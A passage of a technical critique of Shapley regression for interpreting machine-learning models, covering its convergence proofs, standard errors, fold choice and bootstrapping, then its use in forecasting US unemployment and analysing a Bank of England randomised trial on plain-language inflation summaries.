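Joseph (2024) assumes that the model's predictions converge to the true function $f$ as the training sample grows. He also assumes that the observations are independent, that the evaluation data are separate from the training data, and that the inputs include every variable in the data-generating process. The inputs may also include irrelevant variables.

A Shapley regression cannot check the assumption about omitted variables. Suppose the analyst of the simulated experiment had not recorded $z_2$. The best prediction from the other two inputs would be $t+t z_1$, because $z_1z_2$ averages zero at every value of $z_1$. With enough data, both remaining components would have coefficients of one, although the missing $z_1z_2$ term accounts for 57% of the variance of $f$.

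By the first theorem, each Shapley component converges to the corresponding component of $f$. To see why, suppose the model's predictions are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth at every point where the Shapley formula evaluates the model. Each $v(S)$ is an average of such predictions, so it is also within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. Each bracket in the formula is the difference between two of these averages, so it is off by at most $2\varepsilon$. The Shapley value is a weighted average of the brackets, so its error is also at most $2\varepsilon$. An interaction between two inputs uses four averages, so its error is at most $4\varepsilon$.

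This argument requires the model to be accurate at the artificial points that the formula creates by mixing the inputs of different observations. These points resemble real data when the inputs are independent, but many of the combinations never occur when the inputs are correlated. A model that predicts real cases well can be badly wrong about those combinations.

Joseph (2024) prints a different proof. He assumes "without loss of generality" that the inputs are independent, although this is a real restriction, and infers that there are no interactions. That does not follow, since the inputs in his own simulation are independent and two of its three real components are interactions. He adds that a finite number of interaction terms could be included. The earlier version (Joseph, 2019) is clearer because it lists independent inputs as an assumption and describes that assumption as potentially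 strong.

*SHAFF* (2021) proves that estimates of Shapley effects from a slightly modified random forest converge even when the inputs depend strongly on each other. But Shapley effects divide the explained variance of the outcome among the inputs, so the proof does not cover the components that enter a Shapley regression.

### Zero or one

Under the second theorem, the true coefficients can only be zero or one. Suppose a relevant input $x_1$ and an irrelevant input $x_2$ are independent. As the training data grow, the component of $x_1$ approaches its true contribution, so it needs no rescaling and its coefficient is one. The component of $x_2$ is unrelated to the outcome, so its coefficient is zero.

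Both halves of this argument can be right, but under different conditions. If the fitted model stays fixed and only the held-out sample grows, the spurious component keeps its size and its coefficient converges to zero. But the coefficient of the real component then converges to a value that depends on the fitted model, perhaps 0.7 or 1.3. For that coefficient to converge to one, the training sample must grow as well, and then the spurious component itself shrinks towards zero. The printed proof compares the terms of the regression with those of $f$ in this limit. A component of zero contributes nothing whatever its coefficient is, so the comparison cannot show that the coefficient is zero.

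In the linear model, an input's Shapley regression coefficient is its held-out slope divided by its training slope. For an irrelevant input, both slopes are random errors around zero, and both shrink at the same rate as the samples grow. If the two samples are equally large, the ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Whether there are a hundred observations or a million, the coefficient is then outside −1 to 1 half of the time and outside −10 to 10 about 6% of the time.

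The significance test still works, because the standard error is large whenever the coefficient is. Joseph (2024) claims that the probability of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis tends to zero as the sample grows, but a test at the 5% level keeps wrongly rejecting it about 5% of the time. His simulation fits this account better than the theorem, since the spurious coefficients kept varying while their confidence intervals covered zero.

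### Why small components have erratic coefficients

The standard error of a regression slope shows where the wandering comes from. With a single component, the estimated slope is

$$\hat\beta^S=\frac{\sum_i(\phi_i-\bar\phi)\,y_i}{\sum_i(\phi_i-\bar\phi)^2}.$$

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the residuals and $s$ that of the component. If the residuals are independent, the numerator has a variance of $\sigma^2\sum_i(\phi_i-\bar\phi)^2$. Dividing by the square of the denominator leaves $\sigma^2/\sum_i(\phi_i-\bar\phi)^2$, and the sum is approximately $m s^2$. Hence

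$$\operatorname{se}(\hat\beta^S)\approx\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m\;s}.$$

In a regression with several components, $s$ is the standard deviation of the part of the component that the others cannot predict, so overlap between components increases the standard error.

More observations help only if the component does not shrink at the same time. The next table applies the formula to a residual deviation of 0.4. It compares the simulation's treatment component, which has a standard deviation of 0.5 at every sample size, with two hypothetical spurious components. Their standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.32 at 100 observations and fall in proportion to $m^{-1/2}$ and $m^{-1/4}$, respectively. The training and held-out samples are the same size.

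| Observations in each sample | Standard error, treatment | Standard error, spurious component shrinking as $m^{-1/2}$ | Standard error, spurious component shrinking as $m^{-1/4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

In the third column, the shrinking component exactly cancels the benefit of the larger sample. In the last column, a hundred times as much data makes the estimate only about three times as precise, instead of ten.

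In an extreme example, Joseph (2020) retrained the Brazilian support vector machine on the four selected inputs, and the interaction between the course, the earlier score and the intention to save had a coefficient of 3.2 million. Its p-value of 0.424 implies a standard error of about four million. With 13,874 students, the formula then gives the component a standard deviation about two billionths that of the residuals. Another three-way interaction had a coefficient of 1.1 million and three stars, although both interactions had shares of 0.000.

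The formula also gives reason for caution about the threshold of a few hundred to a thousand observations, because the simulated data have little noise. Joseph (2024) describes the noise inconsistently. In the paper's formula, its variance is 10% of the variance of $f$, but in the text, its standard deviation is 10% of that of $f$. Since $f$ has a variance of 1.75, the noise has a standard deviation of either 0.42 or 0.13. Even with the larger figure, a perfect model would explain 91% of the variance in the outcome, which is very high for data about people. If a perfect model could explain only half, the noise variance would be ten times as large, and the same standard errors would require ten times as many observations. The model would also need more data to learn the components.

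Components that vanish also complicate other tests. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) studies a measure that divides predictive performance among the inputs. For an unimportant input, the true value lies at the edge of the possible range and the part of the variance that comes from sampling observations is zero, so an ordinary test can produce too many false positives. To avoid this, the paper splits the data, estimates the input's importance plus a baseline on one part, and compares the result with the baseline estimated on the other.

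*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) derives valid confidence intervals for average absolute Shapley values, which are closely related to the shares, but leaves tests of an input's relevance as an open problem. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) provides a test of no importance for the narrower question of which characteristics explain differences in a treatment's effect. The test uses separate estimates for each set of inputs.

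### Slow learning and many folds

The coefficients of real components may approach one very slowly. The model's error falls in proportion to $m^{-\xi}$, where $m$ is the sample size and $\xi$ is the learning rate. An ordinary regression slope has a rate of 1/2, so halving its error takes four times as much data. Flexible models usually have lower rates because they must estimate the shape of the function as well as its scale.

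Joseph (2020) cites a result by the statistician Charles Stone: for a function with $p$ derivatives and $n$ inputs, the best rate that any method can guarantee is for the error to shrink in proportion to the sample size raised to the power $-p/(2p+n)$. With two derivatives and three inputs, $p/(2p+n)$ is 2/7, or about 0.29. With ten inputs it is 1/7, and halving the error can take 128 times as much data. Particular functions may be easier to learn, but a model that converges to the truth may still be far from it in a sample of ordinary size with dozens of inputs.

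The formula for the number of folds comes from comparing two errors. The model's own error is proportional to $m_{\text{train}}^{-\xi}$, while the sampling error of the coefficients is proportional to $m_{\text{test}}^{-1/2}$. To keep the sampling error from falling below the model's error, Joseph (2020) requires

$$m_{\text{test}}\le m_{\text{train}}^{2\xi}.$$

Small folds meet this condition. With 1,000 observations and a rate of 0.25, $m^{1-2\xi}$ is 31.6, which rounds up to 32, and adding one gives 33 folds. Each fold contains about 30 observations, and its model trains on the other 970. The three models in the simulation had measured rates of 0.25, 0.33 and 0.28, for which the formula gives the following numbers of folds.

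| Learning rate | Data needed to halve the error | Folds with 1,000 observations | Folds with 10,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 times as much | 2 | 2 |
| 0.33 | 8 times as much | 12 | 24 |
| 0.28 | 12 times as much | 22 | 59 |
| 0.25 | 16 times as much | 33 | 101 |

Using many folds mainly widens each fold's confidence interval enough to allow for the model's error. It improves the models only slightly. Going from two folds to 33 raises the training sample from 500 to 970, which at a convergence rate of 0.25 lowers the error by about 15%. Joseph (2020) takes the median coefficient and the median interval limits across the folds. To allow for the random splitting, he doubles the error probability, so a 95% interval counts as a 90% interval.

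Pooling the folds into a single regression would remove this protection, because the interval would again reflect the full sample. The Brazilian results appear to come from such a regression. Their tables list all 13,874 students and fixed effects for the models, and some standard errors are as small as 0.013, which would be surprising for a fold of 35 students. This may be one reason why several coefficients close to one still failed the robustness test.

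The folds do not help with spurious components either. If a spurious component shrinks at the same rate as the model's error, and each fold is as large as the condition allows, then $\sqrt{m_{\text{test}}}$ grows as fast as the component shrinks. The standard error within a fold therefore stays the same however large the whole data set becomes.

In the simulation, Joseph (2020) widened the confidence intervals to allow for slow learning instead of using the folds. Joseph (2019) had made a similar adjustment by reducing the degrees of freedom. At a learning rate of 0.25, a sample of 10,000 counts as 100 observations, which makes the standard error ten times as large. This takes much less computation than training 101 models, but both approaches depend on a good estimate of the learning rate.

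That estimate can be poor, and can make a model that learns quickly appear to learn slowly. Joseph (2019) fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the error and obtained rates from −0.17 to 1.75. For the polynomial process above, the support vector machine's rate was 1.10 without noise and −0.16 with noise. Taken literally, the negative rate means that more data made the model worse, and the formula would give more than 9,000 folds for 1,000 observations. The model had probably already learned almost everything, so its remaining error was nearly all noise and the curve was flat.

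The same may have happened in the Brazilian study, where the learning curves show the total error, including noise that no model could remove. The true learning rate of the random forest could be higher than the estimated 0.187, in which case 393 folds were more than it needed. Joseph (2019) notes that, in tests for robustness, a rate that is too high is a more cautious mistake than one that is too low. A low rate widens the intervals and makes them more likely to include one, so a coefficient some way from one can pass more easily.

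### Refitting the model on new samples

Cross-fitting prevents a model from being evaluated on outcomes it was trained on, but it does not show how much the components would change with different training data. To measure this, Joseph (2024) applies the training bootstrap described earlier within each fold. The spread of the Shapley values across the refitted models gives a confidence interval for each observation's contribution and for averages over many observations. *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Marginal Effects and Shapley Values* uses bootstrapping similarly to estimate standard errors for the average slope of a model's predictions.

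The random division into folds also adds variation, which the analyst can measure by repeating the division. With 33 folds, combining 100 bootstrap samples with 100 random divisions would take 330,000 model fits. Joseph (2024) proposes running the two separately, which takes 6,600 fits, and adding the limits of the two intervals. The combined interval is cautious because it treats the largest deviations from both sources as if they always occurred together. He also shows that the variation from splitting becomes negligible in large samples if the number of folds is above the minimum, so a single division may be enough.

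The bootstrap cannot reveal an error that all the refitted models share. A random forest that flattens a smooth slope will flatten it in almost every bootstrap sample, so the interval may be narrow but around the wrong value. Bootstrapping can also make this error larger, because each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct training observations. If a model's error shrinks with sample size as n^(-0.25), training on 63% of the data raises the error by about 12%. The proof in Joseph (2024) omits this difference by treating the average bootstrap model as equal to the original one. The Shapley regression is better at detecting such errors because it compares the components with real outcomes, and a flattened slope tends to produce a coefficient above one.

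Joseph (2024) suggests that the bootstrap can sometimes replace the regression test. He argues that if the bootstrap shows that a component differs from zero in some region of the data, the analyst can also conclude that its Shapley regression coefficient is positive there. But the proof covers a model whose only component is real, so it assumes what the test is supposed to establish. A chance pattern in the original training sample will also appear in many of the bootstrap samples, because they are all drawn from it. Only outcomes not used in training can show whether the pattern holds elsewhere.

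## Forecasting US unemployment: reading a full results table

Forecasting is a harder setting for Shapley regression than simulation, where an analyst can generate as many observations as the method needs. A forecaster has only one economic history, and the relationships in it can change. Buckmann and Joseph applied Shapley regression in this setting. They forecast how much the US unemployment rate would change over the following year and reported the results for all their inputs in one table. The study came out as a Bank of England working paper in June 2022, and a journal version followed in October 2023.

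### The forecasting exercise

The data come from FRED-MD, a public database of monthly US economic indicators. Buckmann and Joseph picked ten predictors by hand, each meant to capture a different part of the economy. One is the past change in unemployment, measured over twelve months. The other nine are industrial production, consumption, personal income, the S&P 500, business loans, the three-month Treasury bill rate, consumer prices, the oil price and M2, a measure of the money supply. These nine enter as changes over three months. For loans, consumer prices, oil and M2, the input is the change in the growth rate.

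The forecasts cover the 359 months from January 1990 to November 2019. Ordinary cross-fitting would let a model train on data from after the month it forecasts, so Buckmann and Joseph instead refitted each model once a year on all the earlier data. They left a gap before the first forecast, because a twelve-month change isn't known until the twelve months are over. Each forecast averages 300 fitted models, from 30 bootstrap samples for each of ten random seeds (the numbers that start a computer's random choices).

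The most accurate model was gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. Its forecasts missed by 0.559 percentage points on average. Ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large slopes, missed by 0.639, while a forecast from past changes in unemployment alone missed by only 0.608. Most of gradient boosting's advantage over ridge regression came after the financial crisis began in September 2008, when its average error was 0.718 and ridge regression's was 0.886. In the 1990s, the errors were 0.460 and 0.497.

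These forecasts use revised data, which no forecaster had at the time. Buckmann and Joseph repeated the forecasts for 2000 to 2019 with the figures as first published. The one-month delay in publication raised the errors slightly, but they otherwise hardly changed.

### Coefficients and shares

For each of the two models, Buckmann and Joseph regressed the actual changes in unemployment on the ten Shapley components. Three stars mean significance at the 1% level and two mean 5%.

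| Input | Boosting: share coefficient | Boosting: coefficient | Boosting: p-value | Ridge: share coefficient | Ridge: coefficient | Ridge: p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | −0.217∗∗∗ | 1.132 | 0.000 | −0.185∗∗∗ | 2.280 | 0.000 |
| S&P 500 | −0.191∗∗∗ | 0.942 | 0.000 | −0.317∗∗∗ | 0.907 | 0.000 |
| Consumption | −0.177∗∗∗ | 1.103 | 0.000 | −0.173∗∗ | 0.966 | 0.012 |
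| Lagged unemployment | +0.175∗∗∗ | 1.443 | 0.000 | +0.031∗∗∗ | 9.789 | 0.000 |
| Business loans | −0.066∗∗∗ | 3.086 | 0.000 | −0.035∗∗∗ | 5.615 | 0.006 |
| Treasury bill rate | −0.062∗∗∗ | 4.273 | 0.000 | −0.042 | −6.816 | 1.000 |
| Personal income | +0.040 | −0.394 | 0.682 | +0.138 | −0.658 | 0.870 |
| Oil price | −0.035 | 0.298 | 0.387 | −0.055 | −2.256 | 0.973 |
| Consumer prices | +0.021 | 0.272 | 0.438 | +0.014 | −4.294 | 0.875 |
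| M2 money | −0.016 | −8.468 | 1.000 | −0.009 | −18.545 | 0.994 |

Industrial production is the easiest row to read. It has the largest share in the gradient boosting model, 0.217, and its coefficient of 1.132 is close to one. The best fit would require contributions about 13% larger than the model's. The minus sign in this row means that a linear regression associates faster production growth with lower unemployment a year later. The table has no standard errors, so a reader can't tell whether the coefficient differs reliably from one. The p-value, printed as 0.000, is below 0.0005, but that is compatible with any standard error up to about 0.34.

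In the gradient boosting half of the table, the six inputs with the largest shares all have three stars and the other four have none. The method doesn't guarantee this pattern, because the shares are calculated without using the outcomes. The pattern suggests that the model relied mainly on inputs whose contributions also predicted unemployment in later data.

Business loans have a coefficient of 3.086, nearly three times that of industrial production, but a share of only 0.066. The high coefficient means that the model's forecasts moved in the right direction when loans changed, but only by about a third as much as the best fit required, not that loans are more important to the model.

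The Shapley regression multiplies each contribution by its coefficient, so an input's share times its coefficient roughly measures its weight after this correction. This gives 0.25 for industrial production, 0.20 for business loans and 0.26 for the Treasury bill rate. By this measure, the model could have given business loans and the Treasury bill rate each about as much weight as industrial production. The measure is rough because a share averages ratios over many months and because the coefficients were estimated with hindsight.

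M2 money has the smallest share in the gradient boosting half, 0.016, and the largest coefficient in absolute value, −8.468. Extreme coefficients are common for components this small, because the coefficient on a component that hardly varies has a large standard error.

The contrast is even starker for ridge regression, where lagged unemployment has a coefficient of 9.789 but a share of 0.031. In a linear model the coefficient is the held-out slope divided by the training slope, so the model had given past unemployment roughly a tenth of the weight that the later data supported. Because Buckmann and Joseph refitted the model every year, the coefficient combines many such comparisons.

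Personal income, by contrast, accounts for 0.138 of ridge regression's output, more than four times the share of lagged unemployment, but its coefficient is −0.658 with a p-value of 0.870. Its contributions therefore had no positive relation to the actual outcome. A reader who saw only the shares would rank personal income well above lagged unemployment and could not tell that, of the two, only lagged unemployment had helped the forecast.

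### A plus sign for an inverted U

Lagged unemployment has a share coefficient of +0.175 in the gradient boosting half. All four machine-learning models in the study (gradient boosting, a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network) learned an inverted U, in which a steep rise in unemployment over the past year leads to a lower forecast for the next year than a moderate rise. For large increases, the positive sign therefore doesn't have its usual regression meaning, that a larger past rise leads to a higher forecast.

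The plus sign is the sign of the slope in a linear regression. Gradient boosting and ridge regression have the same signs in all ten rows, as expected if both columns take them from the same linear regression. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that the two models learned similar relationships.

The minus sign for business loans has the same problem. Very low and very high values both raised the forecast, so neither sign would be right. The minus sign for the S&P 500 is correct but incomplete, because large falls in share prices raised the unemployment forecast a lot, while large gains lowered it only a little.

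Buckmann and Joseph found that recession months make up much of the downward-sloping part of the inverted U. They added a recession indicator to the model and used the Shapley–Taylor formula to separate the indicator's interaction with lagged unemployment. During recessions, a large past increase in unemployment lowered the forecast further. The main effect of lagged unemployment was still an inverted U. The forecast error barely improved, from 0.559 to 0.554, which suggests that the model could already distinguish recessions from normal times using its other inputs.

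The curves and the table come from different predictions. For the curves, Buckmann and Joseph trained models on random samples from the whole period and predicted the months left out of each sample, so the models could learn from months later than those they predicted. Neighbouring months also have nearly the same twelve-month change, so a left-out month usually had close copies in the training sample. This helps to explain why gradient boosting's error was only 0.431 here. Training on later months cannot fully explain the inverted U, however, because gradient boosting learned a similar curve from data that ended in 2000 or 2008.

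### A p-value of 1.000

Four inputs in the gradient boosting half have no stars, but for different reasons. In this one-sided test, the p-value is the probability of a coefficient at least as high as the estimate if the true value were zero. A p-value near one half means the data show no clear relation in either direction, whereas a p-value near one means the estimate is so strongly negative that almost any chance result would have been higher.

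M2 money has a one-sided p-value of 1.000. Before rounding, the value was at least 0.9995, which corresponds to a t-statistic of −3.29 or lower. A two-sided test would give a p-value of at most 0.001. Taken at face value, the result is strong evidence that M2's contributions had the wrong sign, not that they were unrelated to unemployment. When M2 raised the model's forecast, unemployment tended to turn out lower, given the other components.

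The result for the oil price is much less definite. Its coefficient of 0.298 and p-value of 0.387 imply a standard error of about 1.04 and a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 2.3. The interval includes both zero and one, so the data are compatible with pure noise and also with contributions of exactly the right size. The missing stars reflect only this lack of precision.

The Treasury bill rate has a coefficient of 4.273 with three stars in gradient boosting, but −6.816 with a p-value of 1.000 in ridge regression, where its slope had the wrong sign for the test period. The same input can therefore be useful in one model and harmful in another, so a star applies only to an input's component in a particular model.

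Buckmann and Joseph report six significant inputs for gradient boosting and five for ridge regression, and conclude that nonlinear models can uncover "a richer set of robust predictive relationships". One extra input is weak evidence for this. That input, the Treasury bill rate, also doesn't meet Joseph's own standard for robustness, because its confidence interval lies entirely above one. Its coefficient is 4.273 with a p-value below 0.0005, so the lower end of the interval is at least 1.7. The model's interest rate component is useful for prediction, but its scale is far off.

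They also suggest using the table to improve the model, for example by removing inputs with negative coefficients or adjusting the period until the coefficients align better. This is a reasonable way to find problems, but it uses the test data to choose the model, so p-values from the same 359 months can no longer be interpreted in the same way. Testing the revised model properly would require data from new months, which accumulate slowly.

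### About thirty years of data

The p-values have a more basic problem. Each outcome is a change over twelve months, and the next month's outcome shares eleven of those months, so a forecast that is too low one month will probably be too low the next. The 359 forecasts cover only about 30 twelve-month periods that don't overlap.

Ordinary standard errors assume that the residuals are independent. If neighbouring residuals are correlated, the variance of a slope is larger than the ordinary formula implies, by a factor of about

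$$1+2\sum_{j=1}^{11}\rho_\phi(j)\,\rho_\varepsilon(j).$$

Here $\rho_\phi(j)$ is the correlation of the component with its own value $j$ months earlier, and $\rho_\varepsilon(j)$ is the same for the residual. If monthly changes in unemployment are independent, overlap alone makes $\rho_\varepsilon(j)$ equal to $1-j/12$, and the correction then depends on how slowly the component moves. The table below applies the formula to three simple cases, again assuming independent monthly movements in the first two. Its last column starts from a t-statistic of 3.29, the smallest whose one-sided p-value rounds to 0.000.

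| Component behaves like | Variance multiplied by | Standard error multiplied by | A t-statistic of 3.29 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A three-month change | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.97 |
| A twelve-month change | 8.0 | 2.8 | 1.16 |
| A level that hardly moves within a year | 12 | 3.5 | 0.95 |

A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a t-statistic of about 1.64. Most of the inputs are three-month changes, so they might still be significant after correction, though perhaps with fewer stars. Lagged unemployment is a twelve-month change and would need an uncorrected t-statistic of about 4.7 to remain significant. The actual t-statistics may be well above 3.29, but the printed p-values do not show by how much. Real economic data are also more persistent than these examples assume, which would make the corrections larger.

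Economists usually deal with overlap by using standard errors that allow for correlation between nearby observations, such as those of Newey and West. Buckmann and Joseph don't say which kind they used in the working paper's text or technical appendix. In the recipe in their slides, Joseph and Buckmann specify only "appropriate standard errors". If the table uses ordinary standard errors, its p-values are too extreme in both directions. Correcting them would weaken both the evidence against M2 and the evidence for lagged unemployment.

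The correction clearly matters for another test in the same paper. Buckmann and Joseph compare the models' errors with the Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether one forecast is significantly more accurate than another. They set up the test as if the forecasts were made only one month ahead. In a footnote, they report that when they allow for the twelve-month horizon, there is no significant difference between the random forest and the simple forecast from past unemployment.

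The number of separate economic events is smaller still. Unemployment was at least one percentage point higher than a year earlier for 23 months in a row, from May 2008 to March 2010. These are 23 observations in the regression, but they all come from one crisis. No choice of standard errors can show how the models would have done in other kinds of recession.

### When relationships change

The crisis also explains the odd result for lagged unemployment in ridge regression. Buckmann and Joseph compared models trained on data up to 2000, 2008 and 2019. In the first two ridge models, past changes in unemployment had no predictive power. The slope became clearly positive only when the training data included the crisis, during which unemployment kept rising for a long time. For most of the test period, the model therefore gave lagged unemployment almost no weight, and the Shapley regression multiplied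 its small contributions by nearly ten. The gradient boosting curve kept its shape after the crisis and only became taller.

The same difference appears when the length of the training period changes. Ridge regression's error rose slightly, from 0.61 with a moving window of the latest 20 or 30 years to 0.64 with all the past data. Gradient boosting's error fell from 0.63 with ten years of data to 0.56 with all of it. Buckmann and Joseph's explanation is that different branches and trees can describe different economic conditions, whereas a linear model has to fit one set of coefficients to all of them.

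A single coefficient for 1990 to 2019 averages over such changes. Joseph warned in 2019 that the coefficients can differ between periods. Splitting the table at September 2008 would be a natural check, although the later part would contain only about eleven independent years.

Changing relationships are also the main reason Shapley shares and permutation importance rank the inputs differently in this study. In the random forest, for example, the Treasury bill rate was more important by permutation than by its share. Permutation importance measures how much the forecast error grows when an input is shuffled, so it depends on whether the input's relation to unemployment stayed the same after training, whereas the share depends only on the forecasts.

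Buckmann and Joseph made two changes to find out why the two measures disagreed. First, they kept the shuffling but measured how far the predictions moved instead of how much the error grew. This brought the ranking closer to that of the shares. Second, they measured the error again, but used the models trained on random samples from the whole period, for which training and test data come from the same years. Permutation importance then agreed closely with the shares. The two measures therefore differ most when the model has learned a relationship that later stops holding.

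Only the share can be computed for a new forecast, because permutation importance requires the actual outcome. Buckmann and Joseph consider this an advantage of the share in forecasting. But because the share doesn't use the outcome, an input's share still looks normal when its relationship with unemployment has just broken down.

### Random seeds

Training a gradient boosting model involves random choices, so two runs on the same data give different models. Buckmann and Joseph trained ten versions with different seeds. The shares and the learned curves for the four most important inputs hardly varied. The Shapley values of individual months sometimes differed substantially, and Joseph and Buckmann note in their slides that values in the tails can be unstable. A share averages over 359 months, so much of the random variation cancels out.

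The forecasts also depended on the seed. For a typical month, the highest and lowest of the ten forecasts were 0.27 percentage points apart for the neural network, 0.14 for the random forest and 0.05 for ridge regression. The neural network's range is nearly half its average error. Anyone explaining a single forecast, such as the latest one for a policy committee, should therefore average the Shapley values over many seeds, though a single run may be enough for a chart of the shares.

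Stability across seeds is limited reassurance, though, because all ten models trained on the same history. The comparison does not measure how much the shares would have changed under a different history.

The approximations used to compute the Shapley values mattered less. Ten inputs have only 1,024 coalitions, and Buckmann and Joseph allowed for 2,000. Even 100 coalitions gave accurate values in the two models they checked. They summarised the background data in 25 representative points, and using 100 points instead made little difference.

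### Ninety-seven predictors

Buckmann and Joseph also trained the models on all 97 FRED-MD series that have no missing values. The error fell from 0.58 to 0.55 for the random forest and from 0.64 to 0.58 for ridge regression, but rose from 0.56 to 0.58 for gradient boosting. The shares were spread thinly across the inputs. The ten largest added up to 41% in the random forest, 32% in the support vector machine and 34% in the neural network, and it took 39, 53 and 47 inputs, respectively, to reach 80%.

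Buckmann and Joseph mistakenly describe these percentages as parts of "the variance in the predictions". With so many inputs, a share can differ greatly from a part of the variance. Suppose the top ten inputs split 41% of the total equally, the other 87 split the remaining 59% equally, and all the contributions are uncorrelated and similarly distributed. Each top input's contributions are then about six times as large as those of an input outside the top ten, with about 37 times the variance, so the top ten account for 81% of the variance. Real economic series are correlated, so the true figure could be quite different, but there is no reason to expect 41%.

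The results also differed more between models. The shares from the support vector machine and the neural network had a correlation of 0.93, but their correlation with the random forest's shares was only about 0.7. The learned curves no longer matched across models. Buckmann and Joseph add that a Shapley regression loses statistical power with so many inputs. With 97 coefficients and only about 30 independent years of data, it would have little chance of telling their effects apart.

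Principal components, which compress many correlated series into a few weighted averages, worked better. Three of the nonlinear models reached an error of 0.52 with two components. A linear regression on three components had an error of 0.54, slightly better than gradient boosting with the ten chosen inputs. With principal components, the models learned no quadratic curve for any of the 97 series. Buckmann and Joseph note that a model with only a few components has little room to learn a separate shape for each series. Even so, a good forecast evidently did not require the inverted U.

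Goulet Coulombe (2022) discussed these results in *A Meditation on An Interpretable Machine Learning Workflow*, his comments on the paper at a Bank of England conference. He concluded that if a linear model with three hard-to-interpret components does about as well as a nonlinear model with a few familiar inputs, researchers cannot use accuracy to decide which account of the economy to believe and must choose an interpretation. He leaned towards the familiar inputs, but thought the real obstacle to interpretation in macroeconomics was the large number of highly correlated series.

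### The table as a means of communication

The case for the table is that economists and many policymakers already know how to read a column of signed numbers with significance stars. In a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Joseph (2019) argued that because Shapley values add up to the prediction, an analyst can rewrite any model as a linear regression on those values and apply the usual tests. Buckmann and Joseph recommend the gradient boosting half of the table for decision makers who know regression analysis, and the comparison with ridge regression for analysts.

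They caution that no single statistic, including the Shapley share coefficient, can fully convey a complex nonlinear model. They therefore also recommend showing decision makers the learned curves of a single model, provided that the curves are robust. This seems essential for lagged unemployment and business loans, whose entries are easy to misread because they look like ordinary regression coefficients. Anyone who reads the entry +0.175 that way will misjudge the effect of a steep rise in unemployment. A version of the table for decision makers would be safer with a small plot of each curve in place of the sign, and with a separate mark for coefficients that are significantly negative.

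Goulet Coulombe praised the paper as a solid guide to interpreting black-box models, but warned that hardly anyone will believe such an interpretation without an economic rationale. As an alternative, he described building models that are interpretable from the start, with a minimum of economic theory in their structure. Buckmann has since worked on this approach too. In *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods*, Buckmann and Potjagailo describe models that separate, for example, the effects of supply and demand on inflation, and report that these models still predict well.

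## A Bank of England randomised trial: different coefficients in different groups

The main real-world case in Joseph (2024) is a randomised trial on how well the public understands the Bank of England. Each person is a separate observation and the researchers decide who receives the treatment, so the trial avoids two problems in the unemployment study, where neighbouring months overlap and nobody controls the inputs.

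### The trial

*Enhancing central bank communications with behavioural insights* (Bholat, Broughton and colleagues, 2018) reports an online experiment from April and May 2018. Each participant read one of four summaries of the Bank's latest Inflation Report, assigned at random, and was then tested on comprehension. Joseph compares two of the four groups. The control group read the Bank's usual summary, 879 words of technical prose at university reading level. The treatment group read a "relatable" summary of 407 words, which a ten-year-old could read according to a standard readability formula. It used everyday words and examples, such as what 2% inflation does to the price of a £100 basket of goods.

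The average score was 2.53 out of seven in the control group and 3.80 in the treatment group, a gain of 1.27 points, or about 50%. Five of the seven questions covered the content of the summary, and two asked readers to apply it. One of those asked how much a friend who now spends £100 a week on groceries should budget for next year. The relatable summary nearly gave the answer, which may explain part of the gain. In the original regressions, the five content questions account for 0.83 points of the gain and the two applied questions for 0.47.

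Joseph gives the sample size as 1,066, but his two groups, of 538 and 628 people, add up to 1,166. Bholat and colleagues report the same group sizes for people who completed the experiment, so 1,166 is correct.

### From predictions to treatment effects

Nobody in the trial read both summaries, so an individual's treatment effect cannot be observed. A model can estimate it by predicting the person's score with and without the treatment and taking the difference. Joseph uses the Shapley–Taylor formula to split this difference into parts.

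Any term that doesn't involve the treatment, such as the main effect of age, is the same in both predictions and cancels. Joseph uses the control group as background data, so the terms that do involve the treatment are zero when it is off, because it then equals its background value. What remains is

$$\hat\tau_i=\phi_t+\phi_{t,\text{age}}+\phi_{t,\text{income}}+\phi_{t,\text{gender}}+\phi_{t,\text{rest}} .$$

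The first term is the same for everyone. It is the change in the prediction when the treatment is switched on and all other inputs take the values found in the control group, which makes it an estimate of the average effect. In the notation of the Shapley formula, the age term is

$$\phi_{t,\text{age}}=\bigl[v(\{t,\text{age}\})-v(\{\text{age}\})\bigr]-\bigl[v(\{t\})-v(\emptyset)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the average effect for people of this person's age, and the second is the average effect overall. The age term is therefore how far the modelled effect at this age is above or below the overall average. Joseph sets the order of the decomposition to three, so the last term contains interactions among three or more inputs, as well as the treatment's interactions with the remaining characteristics.

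Joseph applied this to seven models. A random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network predict the score directly. A causal forest uses trees to split people into subgroups with different treatment effects. The other three are X-learners, which model the trial's two groups separately and use each group's model to estimate what people in the other group would have scored had they been in it. They then fit a further model to the resulting individual effects. For the causal forest and the X-learners, Joseph decomposes the estimated effects themselves.

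### Similar averages, different coefficients

To check the estimated effects against the real scores, Joseph ran a Shapley regression with a single component, the whole treatment effect:

$$y_i=c+\beta^S_t\,\hat\tau_i+\varepsilon_i .$$

He ran the regression once on everyone and once on the treated people alone. In a third regression, also on the treated, he replaced the whole effect with the age term. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

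| Model | Average effect on the treated | Coefficient, full sample | Coefficient, treated only | Coefficient of the age term, treated only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.28 | 0.89 | 0.33 (−0.33 to 0.94) | 0.92 (−0.55 to 2.25) |
| Support vector machine | 1.25 | 1.02 | 0.99 (−0.16 to 2.09) | 5.01 (3.57 to 6.68) |
| Neural network | 1.21 | 0.91 | 0.30 (−0.76 to 1.50) | 3.00 (−2.52 to 8.81) |
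| Causal forest | 1.19 | 1.01 | 0.24 (−1.38 to 1.76) | 0.21 (−5.73 to 6.22) |
| X-learner, random forest | 1.31 | 0.95 | 0.70 (0.08 to 1.29) | 1.65 (−0.11 to 3.13) |
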